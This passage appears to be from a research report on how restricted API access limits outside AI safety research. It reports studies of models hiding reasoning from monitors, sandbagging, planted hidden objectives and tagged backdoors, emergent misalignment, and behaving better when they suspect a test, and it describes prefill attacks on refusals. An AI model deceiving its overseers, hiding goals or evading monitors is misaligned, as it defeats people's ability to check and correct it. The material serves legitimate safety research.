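Suppose an agent reads an email saying that nobody is checking the accounts, then conceals a loss several steps later. A researcher might want to change that email, keep the rest of the conversation and the agent's reasoning unchanged, and rerun the last step. If the agent still concealed the loss, the email's wording probably didn't directly affect the decision.

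Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains why this experiment no longer works on its newest models. The API returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before a thinking block have changed since the model produced it. This rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A group with an older account could therefore publish an editing experiment on Opus 5.5 that a group with only newer accounts can't repeat.

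A customer can have the API drop the affected reasoning so that the edited request goes through. But the researcher has then changed both the email and the model's access to its earlier reasoning. To correct for this, the researcher can make a harmless edit at the same point in the comparison run, so that both runs lose the same reasoning. The comparison is then fair, but it describes a model that has lost part of its reasoning, which is not how the agent normally works.

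From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes reasoning when a customer inserts or edits something before it, but not when they delete a whole item. A researcher could therefore delete the email and keep the reasoning that follows, if the conversation still makes sense without it, but rewording the email would remove that reasoning. OpenAI's response includes a field explaining any removal, so researchers can at least exclude affected runs.

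Sharing reasoning between teams is harder still, because reasoning from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, but this doesn't help teams at different universities. If a team loads a conversation from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without an error. Without its earlier reasoning, the model may act differently, and the team might wrongly report that the original result doesn't replicate. OpenAI similarly removes reasoning that comes from another organisation.

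The second team can always rerun the whole conversation from the beginning. The model will reason afresh, so this tests whether the behaviour recurs in general. It can't show how often the model would make the same choice from the exact point the first team reached. This limit matters most for rare behaviour. If a model hides a loss in one conversation out of a thousand, a second team that can't start from the first team's conversation may need thousands of runs to find another case.

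Researchers also can't move reasoning freely between models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning, but no other model can read theirs. Researchers therefore can't give Fable 5.2's reasoning to Opus 5.5 to see whether Opus 5.5 reaches the same decision.

### Why labs hide traces

The main reason is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says that some distillers work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that the models they train can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It applied the editing rule to new accounts first because it saw the most abuse there. The account restriction also protects privacy, since reasoning can contain private information that isn't visible to someone sharing a transcript, and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban.

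Misuse is another concern. As Davies and Bearman point out, a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

OpenAI also had a safety reason for hiding traces. If the public could read them, the company would be under pressure to train the model to keep them presentable. According to the Social Science Research Council, OpenAI feared that this training would teach the model to stop writing down its "bad thoughts", which would defeat the purpose of reading the trace.

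As with safety classifiers, the case for withholding raw reasoning traces from the public is stronger than the case for withholding them from vetted researchers. Labs face little pressure to make a trace presentable when only a few dozen people under contract can read it. Davies and Bearman accept that copying and dangerous content are real risks, so they recommend access only for qualified third parties on agreed terms. Labs have already given some evaluators raw traces on such terms. The privacy argument is weak when a team wrote all the test material itself, and two universities running a joint study could reasonably ask Anthropic to link their accounts.

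Distillation is the hardest objection to answer, because a large set of traces on difficult tasks would be valuable to a competitor no matter who leaked it. For some studies, though, the lab could keep the traces and return only counts, as it could for blocked prompts. A short program can check whether a trace is in lowercase or mentions a hint. This wouldn't suit exploratory work, where researchers read traces because they don't yet know what to look for.

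### When models write down less

Access to traces is less useful if they contain less of the model's reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misconduct from GPT-6 Astra's traces compared with earlier models. Most of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests but remained on two others, including the health questions about a patient's opinion.

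Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes, so the reassuring results from the original 13 models don't extend to it. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed CoT-Control's instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

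OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*). Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this, and says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that frontier models can do consequential computation that leaves no readable trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

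Traces can still be useful, though. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a task that requires written reasoning should still leave evidence. In a sabotage test on a copy of OpenAI's systems, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor with access to both its trace and its actions. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

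OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each request, so outsiders can measure how often a model's trace is short or empty, and whether that changes from one model to the next. They can't check whether the longer traces still reveal what the model is doing. Even raw traces wouldn't settle every case, because deliberate underperformance on a test may not require written reasoning and is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability by looking only at the model's actions.

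## Withdrawn sampling, probability and prefill controls

Researchers who can't read a model's reasoning can still study its behaviour by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. Several request settings used to make this cheaper or more informative by letting researchers change how the software picked each token, read the token probabilities, or write the first words of the answer. Anthropic has removed most of these settings from its newer models, and OpenAI restricts them on its reasoning models.

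### What the settings do

The temperature T affects how a model's scores for possible next tokens become probabilities. Some interfaces also let the customer add a number b(i), called a logit bias, to the score z(i) of a chosen token i, which changes the formula to:

p(i) = exp((z(i) + b(i))/T) / Σ exp((z(j) + b(j))/T)

If a model at a temperature of 1 answers a dilemma with the honest option "A" 80% of the time and the deceptive option "B" 20% of the time, the odds of A over B are 4 to 1. A temperature of T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, and B falls to about 6%. At 2, they become 2 to 1, and B rises to 33%.

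Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw: top_k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

| Setting | What it does | A safety measurement that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Makes unlikely tokens more or less common | Does a model that refuses at the default setting still refuse at a higher one? |
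| top_p, top_k | Remove unlikely tokens | Do harmful answers begin only with tokens that these settings would remove? |
| Log probabilities | Report how likely each token was | How close did the model come to choosing the deceptive option? |
| Logit bias | Makes chosen tokens more or less likely | Does the model find another way to refuse if it can't write "Sorry"? |
| Seed | Fixes the random numbers used in the draw | Can a second team reproduce one particular harmful answer? |
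| Prefill | Supplies the start of the answer | Does the model stop once its answer has begun to comply? |
| Forced tool choice | Makes the model call a tool | Which action does an agent take when it can't just reply in text? |

### When the settings disappeared

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the company restricted its models' settings over more than a year. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top_p in the same request, and Anthropic applied the same rule to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that autumn. Opus 4.6 dropped prefill on 5 February 2026. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but the default, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). Anthropic began removing forced tool calls with Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026.

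| Claude model | Non-default sampling | Prefill | Forced tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Temperature or top_p, not both | Yes, with thinking off | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Opus 5 (July 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | No | No | No |
| Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | No | No | No |

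Haiku 5.5 is a newer model but still has a control that the larger models in its family have lost. On older models, the remaining controls have become less convenient to use. In August 2026, Anthropic removed temperature, top_p and top_k from the standard request functions in its Python library, so researchers who want to set them on Sonnet 4.6 have to use an older version of the library or work around the new one.

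OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top_p and top_k as "ignored" on Sonnet 5, whereas Anthropic's API rejects non-default values. A researcher who compared the model's honesty at temperatures of 0.2 and 1 through OpenRouter would find no difference, and might conclude that temperature doesn't affect it.

OpenAI's original GPT-5 accepted only a temperature of 1 and returned no log probabilities. OpenAI later restored some control over temperature. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more of the company's reasoning models now accept temperature and top_p when the effort level is "none". They also accept frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition. A request that sets a temperature but no effort level works on GPT-5.4 and fails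 on GPT-5.5, because the two models have different defaults. The developer complains that OpenAI's reference pages don't list which models accept which settings.

GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none". If OpenAI still allows temperature changes only at that level, researchers can't make them on its flagship model.

According to an article republished by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Google returns log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never offered them. In 2023, OpenAI gave customers log probabilities and Google did not. The article's comparison doesn't cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so a researcher planning to study either should send a test request first.

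### The cost of measuring a rare harmful answer

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt once in 10,000 times. If customers send a million such prompts a day, the model will produce about 100 harmful answers daily. An outsider without log probabilities has to find this rate by sampling. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in n samples is:

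1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, a tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That many samples would produce three harmful answers on average. If they produced exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. That is enough to show that the problem exists, but not to tell whether the next model gives harmful answers half as often.

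A more precise estimate takes many more samples. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate itself, is:

√((1 − p)/(np))

Bringing it down to 10% takes about a million samples, which would contain around 100 harmful answers.

Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic, so a 500-token answer costs two cents. The smaller run would cost about $600 and the larger one about $20,000. A 200-token prompt would add $1,600 to the larger run. If thinking raised the average reply from 500 tokens to 2,000, the larger run's output alone would cost $80,000.

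Researchers who don't need immediate answers can send requests to Anthropic in batches at half price. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a batch price of $10 per million output tokens for that model, so a million 500-token answers would cost $5,000. Researchers who want only the average rate across many prompts can also spread the million samples over all of them. But measuring the rate for each of 100 prompts separately on Fable 5.2, to the same precision, would cost about $2 million at the standard price.

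Someone also has to identify the harmful answers. An automated grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would add about 1,000 false alarms to the 100 real cases.

### Answers that sampling can't find

Some rare answers won't appear however many samples a researcher buys, because top_p removes them. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 95% of the time, "Sorry" 4.5% of the time and "Sure" 0.01% of the time, with other tokens making up the rest. If top_p is 0.99, the software keeps "I" and "Sorry", which total 99.5%, and removes everything else, so the model can never begin with "Sure".

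In May 2025, Anthropic lowered its default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answers and reduce tool errors. Customers could change it back. On Amazon's cloud, they still can with Fable 5, which accepts any top_p from 0.99 up to but not including 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5.1 accepts only 0.99 or no value, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

This hides how much the model's good behaviour depends on the cut-off, but it doesn't bias an estimate of how often ordinary users get a harmful answer, because the same cut-off applies to them. Some rare answers are still possible under top_p. A harmful reply might depend on four choices in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The whole reply then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but a top_p of 0.99 keeps all four choices because each is likely enough on its own.

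### When log probabilities would replace sampling

If the harmful answer is a single known token, such as "B" in a two-option dilemma, one request for log probabilities can replace the million samples.

The method also works for a longer answer with fixed wording. Suppose the prompt contains a password and tells the model to keep it secret. The probability that the model's reply is exactly that password is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

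log p(text) = Σ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

To calculate this for a password the model didn't write, the researcher has to supply the password. One way is to prefill the first token, look up the probability of the second, prefill both, and so on. An interface with log probabilities but no prefill could therefore score a one-token answer but not most longer ones. A list of the 20 most likely tokens may also leave out the one the researcher needs. The researcher then knows only that the missing token is no more likely than the twentieth.

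Log probabilities are much less useful when a harmful answer can take many forms. A model can threaten a user in countless ways, each very unlikely, and nobody can list them all to add up their probabilities. Sampling doesn't require a list, because the researcher can recognise a threat after the model has written it.

When the model reasons first, how many samples log probabilities save depends on how much the probability of B varies from one trace to the next. Suppose such a model chooses B once in 10,000 times. If every trace gives B a probability of about 1 in 10,000, a few traces with log probabilities would be enough to estimate that rate. If instead one trace in 10,000 leads the model to choose B and the others almost never do, the researcher would need about as many traces as with ordinary sampling. The researcher can't know beforehand which case applies.

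Raising the temperature can also reduce the number of samples needed. If the odds of B against A are about 1 to 10,000 at a temperature of 1, they are about 1 to 100 at a temperature of 2. A researcher could measure the odds at 2 and square them to estimate the odds at 1. About 41,000 samples would then give the 10% precision that otherwise takes a million. This works only for short, fixed answers without reasoning, on an interface that accepts a temperature of 2 and doesn't remove unlikely tokens. Software that runs open-weight models meets both interface conditions.

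### Temperature zero and repeatability

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Many developers used this setting to get the same answer every time. But *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* notes that, according to Anthropic, the setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions inside the model. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks first. Every later token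 then follows from different text. A seed doesn't prevent this because it fixes only the random numbers used in the draw, so the scores can still vary.

Temperature zero is also the wrong setting for measuring how often a model does something. A model that deceives 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 would look honest at zero, because its most likely answer is honest. Researchers have lost a way to reduce random variation when testing whether a small change to a prompt alters the model's most likely answer. They can still compare rates over repeated samples at the default setting, but this costs more.

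Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, deliberately used the default settings. The study gave two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro data that showed a correlation without proving a cause. In one case, a firm had cut its report-writing time by 40% after adopting AI, but had also changed how it worked. The models pointed out specific problems with the causal claim in 91.7% to 100% of answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for management advice.

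Okumura left the temperature at each company's default, both to match ordinary use and because setting it to zero would have defeated the purpose of running each prompt ten times. Each model's default was the same for both kinds of prompt, so the choice of temperature does not weaken the evidence for the fall within each model. Comparisons between models are weaker because, as Okumura acknowledges, the defaults may differ. Part of the gap between Gemini's 6.7% and Opus's 18.3%, for example, could come from the settings, though the study found no statistically significant difference between the models. Nobody could rerun the whole study at a common temperature of 0.5, because Opus 4.7 would reject that setting.

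### What prompts can and can't replace

Anthropic suggests a substitute for most of the withdrawn settings, usually a different prompt. For Sonnet 5, its *migration guide* advises customers to remove the sampling parameters and guide the model through prompting. That may be enough for someone who wants livelier prose, but no instruction is known to change odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1, and any instruction adds text that can itself affect the model's output.

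Prefill is harder to replace. In a typical safety test, the researcher sends a harmful request, writes "Sure, here are the steps:" as the start of the model's answer, and checks whether the model continues or stops. This shows whether the model's caution extends beyond its first few words. On Sonnet 5.5, requests with a prefill fail with a message that the conversation "must end with a user message", according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*.

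The guide recommends moving the unfinished text into the user's message, with a note that the previous response was interrupted and a request to continue. This changes what a test of harmful compliance measures. With prefill, the model is already partway through the answer, whereas here it reads a request to complete a harmful text, which it can refuse like any other. The researcher could instead present the partial answer as a complete earlier turn by the model and then ask it to continue. That is closer to the original test, but the model still begins a new turn, where it can reconsider.

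Prefill was also an imperfect test of natural behaviour. The O'Reilly article notes that models can sometimes detect when someone else has written the start of their answer. A model that stops after a prefilled opening may have stopped because it detected the prefill, and it might have continued if it had generated the same words itself.

Anthropic's structured outputs are a good substitute for prefilling when the goal is to control the form of an answer. They make the answer follow a format the customer defines, which can include a fixed list of options. A researcher can use them on Fable 5.2 to get a plain "A" or "B", where an older study might have prefilled "My answer is". The model can still reason before it answers, and the researcher still can't see how close the choice was.

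Forced tool choice had two versions. "Any" required the model to call one of the available tools, and "tool" required it to call the one the customer named. Suppose an agent discovers fraud and has two tools, one to report it and one to delete the evidence. Under "any", every run ends in one action or the other. Fable 5.2 accepts only "auto", which lets the model decide whether to call a tool, and "none", which forbids tool calls. Under "auto", the agent may write a paragraph about the dilemma and do nothing. If that happens in 300 of 1,000 runs, the researcher doesn't know which tool the agent would have picked in those 300.

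When an application needs a particular tool call, Anthropic suggests inserting a system message that names the tool, says the call is required, and tells Claude to begin with it. Claude may still not comply. For the fraud test, the researcher would have to adapt the message to require a call without naming either tool. The researcher could also use structured outputs to make the model choose between the names of the two tools, but choosing a tool's name may be different from calling the tool.

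Losing forced tool calls matters less for studies of realistic behaviour, because real agents can usually decline to act. Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced calls, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* explains that the response begins with the call and contains no thinking. A forced call therefore measures a decision made without reasoning, which may differ from what the agent would do after reasoning.

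### Why companies restrict the settings

Anthropic's migration guides explain how customers can manage without the old settings, but not why the company removed them. The O'Reilly article discusses several possible reasons. Log probabilities help with distillation, because a copied model learns more from each example when the data includes the probabilities the original assigned to alternative outputs. Attackers can use prefill to bypass refusals, and the article cites a study in which such attacks worked very well even against leading open-weight models. Most customers build chat products and don't need the extra complexity. Research in 2024 also showed that probability outputs could leak some of a model's parameters.

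Anthropic's documentation supports the concern about prefill. The Sonnet 5.5 guide lists "unwanted refusals" among customers' reasons for using prefill, and customers can try the same technique on justified refusals. A technical conflict with reasoning can't fully explain the removal of prefill, since Haiku 5.5 rejects it even when thinking is off. Such a conflict is more plausible for forced tool calls, which leave no room for the model to think first.

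The case for fixing the temperature is weaker. A higher temperature can make a harmful answer more likely, but an attacker can also get an unlikely answer by repeating the prompt. Watermarking may have contributed to the restriction, though Anthropic hasn't given it as a reason. Anthropic watermarks text from several models so that others can identify it as AI-generated, and says that Sonnet 4.6's text might not be watermarked if the customer has changed the sampling settings.

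The article argues that companies could offer these controls through a separate, more advanced endpoint (an address for API requests with its own rules). OpenAI and Google each already run more than one endpoint. The article says all developers should have this access, and suggests that classifiers could screen prefilled text as they already screen prompts. But classifiers miss some attacks, and screening prefills wouldn't stop distillation or parameter leakage.

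Limiting the controls to vetted researchers would avoid much of that risk. Temperature and top_p would be easiest to restore, since Anthropic still supports them on Sonnet 4.6. The main work would be maintaining and testing extra settings for a small group of users. Prefill carries more risk because someone could steal or misuse a researcher's account, but a company can monitor a few dozen accounts far more closely than millions. The company could also limit researchers to approved prefills, which would be enough for a standard test of whether models recover from them.

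Log probabilities need the most care because even a trusted researcher's data could leak. A company could return probabilities only for answers the researcher names in advance, such as "A" and "B", and cap the number of requests. That would reveal far less than returning probabilities for 20 tokens at every step, though it might not remove the risk entirely. On a model that always reasons, one request would be enough only if the company also let the researcher turn reasoning off.

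## Fine-tuning, model internals and open-weight substitutes

Temperature, prefill and other request settings change how a researcher queries a trained model, but they can't change what the model has learned, and they reveal little of the computation behind an answer. A researcher studying how a harmful trait arises has to train a model and see whether the trait appears. Testing whether a model has a hidden goal, or behaves well only because the prompt looks like a test, may require reading or changing its activations.

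Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't give ordinary customers access to activations. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its models, but it is now closing that service.

### A finding that depended on fine-tuning

The best-known safety result from OpenAI's fine-tuning service is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. The team had no access to the model's weights. It sent its data to OpenAI, got back the name of a new model, and asked that model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

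On the eight questions in the main test, the new model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included assertions that AI should enslave humans and advice that could injure the user. GPT-4o without the extra training gave none. The new model's rate was about 6% on a wider set of 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, so the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

The team then changed the training data to find out what had caused the effect:

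| Training data | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Main experiment | About 20% misaligned |
| Secure code | Does any training on code do this? | Almost no misaligned answers |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a security class | Is it the code, or the apparent intent? | Almost no misaligned answers |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Has the training just removed refusals? | Few misaligned answers, but far more compliance with harmful requests |
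| Insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain tag | Can the trait stay hidden? | About 50% misaligned with the tag, under 0.1% without it |

In the security-class version, the assistant wrote the same code and only the user's request was different. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the model seems to have learned from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm an unsuspecting user. Prompting can't establish this, because telling GPT-4o to act like a villain doesn't show which training examples would make it act like one.

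An auditor who tested the version with the tag without knowing the tag would have seen fewer than one bad answer in 1,000.

Outsiders could find emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but couldn't examine the model's activations to look for the mechanism. OpenAI's own researchers had that access. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature, linked to morally dubious characters, that strongly influenced the misaligned behaviour.

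Later results on open-weight models are mixed about how general the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 models and found that misalignment recurred across repeated training runs in only two. The effect was concentrated in the largest models. In another, Dickson found misalignment in well under 1% of answers, about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. The security-class control also worked less well in Dickson's study, where it raised misalignment significantly above the original model's rate.

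Other training data produced much higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on bad advice in a single field, with 168 prompts from outside that field and eight answers per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the finance model 34.5%. A single figure for emergent misalignment would mean little, because the rate depends on the model, the training data and the questions.

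The same study also measured the change without sampling. It took pairs of fixed answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one aligned, and compared the log-likelihood ℓ that each model assigned to them:

ΔS = [ℓ_tuned(misaligned) − ℓ_tuned(aligned)] − [ℓ_original(misaligned) − ℓ_original(aligned)]

A positive ΔS means fine-tuning moved the model towards the misaligned answer, even if the model would still rarely write it. In each of the three models, ΔS was positive for nine of the ten pairs held back for validation. The misaligned answers all came from the medical model, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. To repeat the measurement on a closed model, a researcher would need to fine-tune it and get log probabilities for text the model didn't write.

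### What ends when OpenAI closes fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining self-serve customers |

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o will happen on 14 January 2027. A researcher who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January will have about nine days to test the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

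Independent replication became difficult well before the final date, because groups new to OpenAI's fine-tuning service haven't been able to start since May. Since July, even a group that had used the service in 2025 could have lost access by leaving its fine-tuned models idle for two months.

Several follow-ups to the GPT-4o study will become impossible in January. Researchers won't be able to train repeated copies to see how much the rate varies by chance, which matters because only two of the 12 open-weight models gave consistent results. They also won't be able to add a new control, such as insecure code that the assistant openly warns about, test whether mixing in harmless examples prevents the effect, or find the smallest number of bad examples that causes it. They can still ask new questions of the models they have already trained, but only until the base models are withdrawn.

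The closure affects research on the newest models less, because outsiders may never have been able to fine-tune them. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that customers could fine-tune only GPT-4.1 models on examples and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. If that is right, nobody outside OpenAI has had a self-serve way to test whether training GPT-6 Astra on insecure code would corrupt its behavior.

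OpenAI's timetable doesn't explain the decision. One developer in the thread guessed that the company was short of computing power. There is also a safety argument for it, since Betley and colleagues showed that a customer with a few thousand examples can turn a well-behaved model into a harmful one. A lab could let researchers fine-tune with less risk by checking their data and keeping the resulting model on its own servers. Testing the finished model would be less reliable, because the version with the tag would pass any test that omitted the tag.

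Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model is hiding. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. One team trained some models to do worse than they could, and another tried to identify them, but black-box access wasn't enough to do this. Training a model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

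### Searching for a planted goal

A hidden goal is hard to study in a real model because nobody knows whether there is one to find. In an auditing game, researchers avoid this problem by planting one. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from the reward model, the system that grades answers during training. The model learned about a set of quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and exploited them even when this made its answers worse. The researchers then trained it to conceal the objective.

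Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used interpretability tools, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth had only API access and did not find the objective.

This result is weak evidence that outsiders need deeper access. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among the four teams would have had a one in four chance of falling on the team with the API. The teams also differed in skill and in the methods they tried. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. This matters in practice because a lab could let an auditor search its training data without opening the model's internals.

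People who have learned the answer can't play again, so human auditing games will always be small. Researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each audit without knowing the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to compare tools on 56 models.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of almost 900 investigations per set. It could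 make ten guesses in each investigation.

The table shows some of the results. The last column compares the study's tools with Anthropic's current interface.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Audits that found the behaviour | Available to customers on Fable 5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lets the agent write system prompts and hold conversations | 35.5% | Yes |
| Petri transcripts | Supply test conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% | Yes |
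| Prefill, with generated prompts | Writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% | No |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | Makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% | No |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | Makes the model continue raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% | No |
| Honesty steering | Alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% | No |

"Generated prompts" means that a second model wrote many varied inputs and ran them all. Without this help, when the agent had to write its own inputs for prefill, user sampling or text completion, it did no better than with chat alone.

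The best tools in the study were all black-box, but "black-box" here includes controls that companies have withdrawn or never offered on their current chat models. An outsider auditing Fable 5.2 can't prefill an answer or take the model out of its conversation format, so they would be left with something close to the 35.5% condition. The results support restoring prefill more than they support doing without access to internals.

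The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in eight of 16 audits, compared with one of 16 without them. It found the scepticism in 15 audits when it used prefill with generated prompts. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

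Part of the problem was that the agent used its evidence poorly. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. In another case, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the format of programming contests, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have used the same evidence better. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, goals planted by narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to find than goals that arise gradually during ordinary training.

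Black-box methods do much worse when the behaviour is narrow. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to serve one person's or organisation's interests only under a certain condition. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition. Detection rose modestly when the auditors also knew whom the model served. Each test used only 30 answers, so a zero in one test is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%, but the result was zero for every technique and every trained model. Automated conversations run with Petri also didn't reliably distinguish these models from normal ones. These failures don't show that white-box tools would have succeeded.

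Jordan Taylor, a UK AISI researcher giving a personal view on the forum LessWrong, thinks auditors today can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of it, for example with white-box techniques or prefill. Taylor also thinks current models may be "easy mode", and that future ones may be better at subverting an audit and working out their situation.

### When good behaviour may depend on suspecting a test

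Another problem for an auditor who finds nothing wrong is that the model may have recognised the audit, as may have happened in Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo had already argued in May 2026 that evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with AVERI, another AI auditing organisation, bases the argument on three experiments.

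In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning traces of o3. When it removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the edits changed only the trace and not the scenario, this is much better evidence than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour. Ordinary customers can't run this experiment because they can't edit the raw trace.

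Editing can't help when a model suspects a test without writing it down. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview, an earlier model, using probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. It found unwritten awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time and stated awareness 0.8% of the time. A different tool, which translates activations into words, showed signs of awareness 16% of the time in cases where the model had never mentioned it. The measured rate can therefore depend heavily on the tool and the test.

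In the third experiment, Anthropic suppressed the awareness itself, through a method known as steering. In its simplest form, a researcher records the activations h on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, and takes the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h on test-like prompts) − mean(h on real-looking prompts)

While the model is running, the researcher subtracts a multiple of that direction:

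h′ = h − αv

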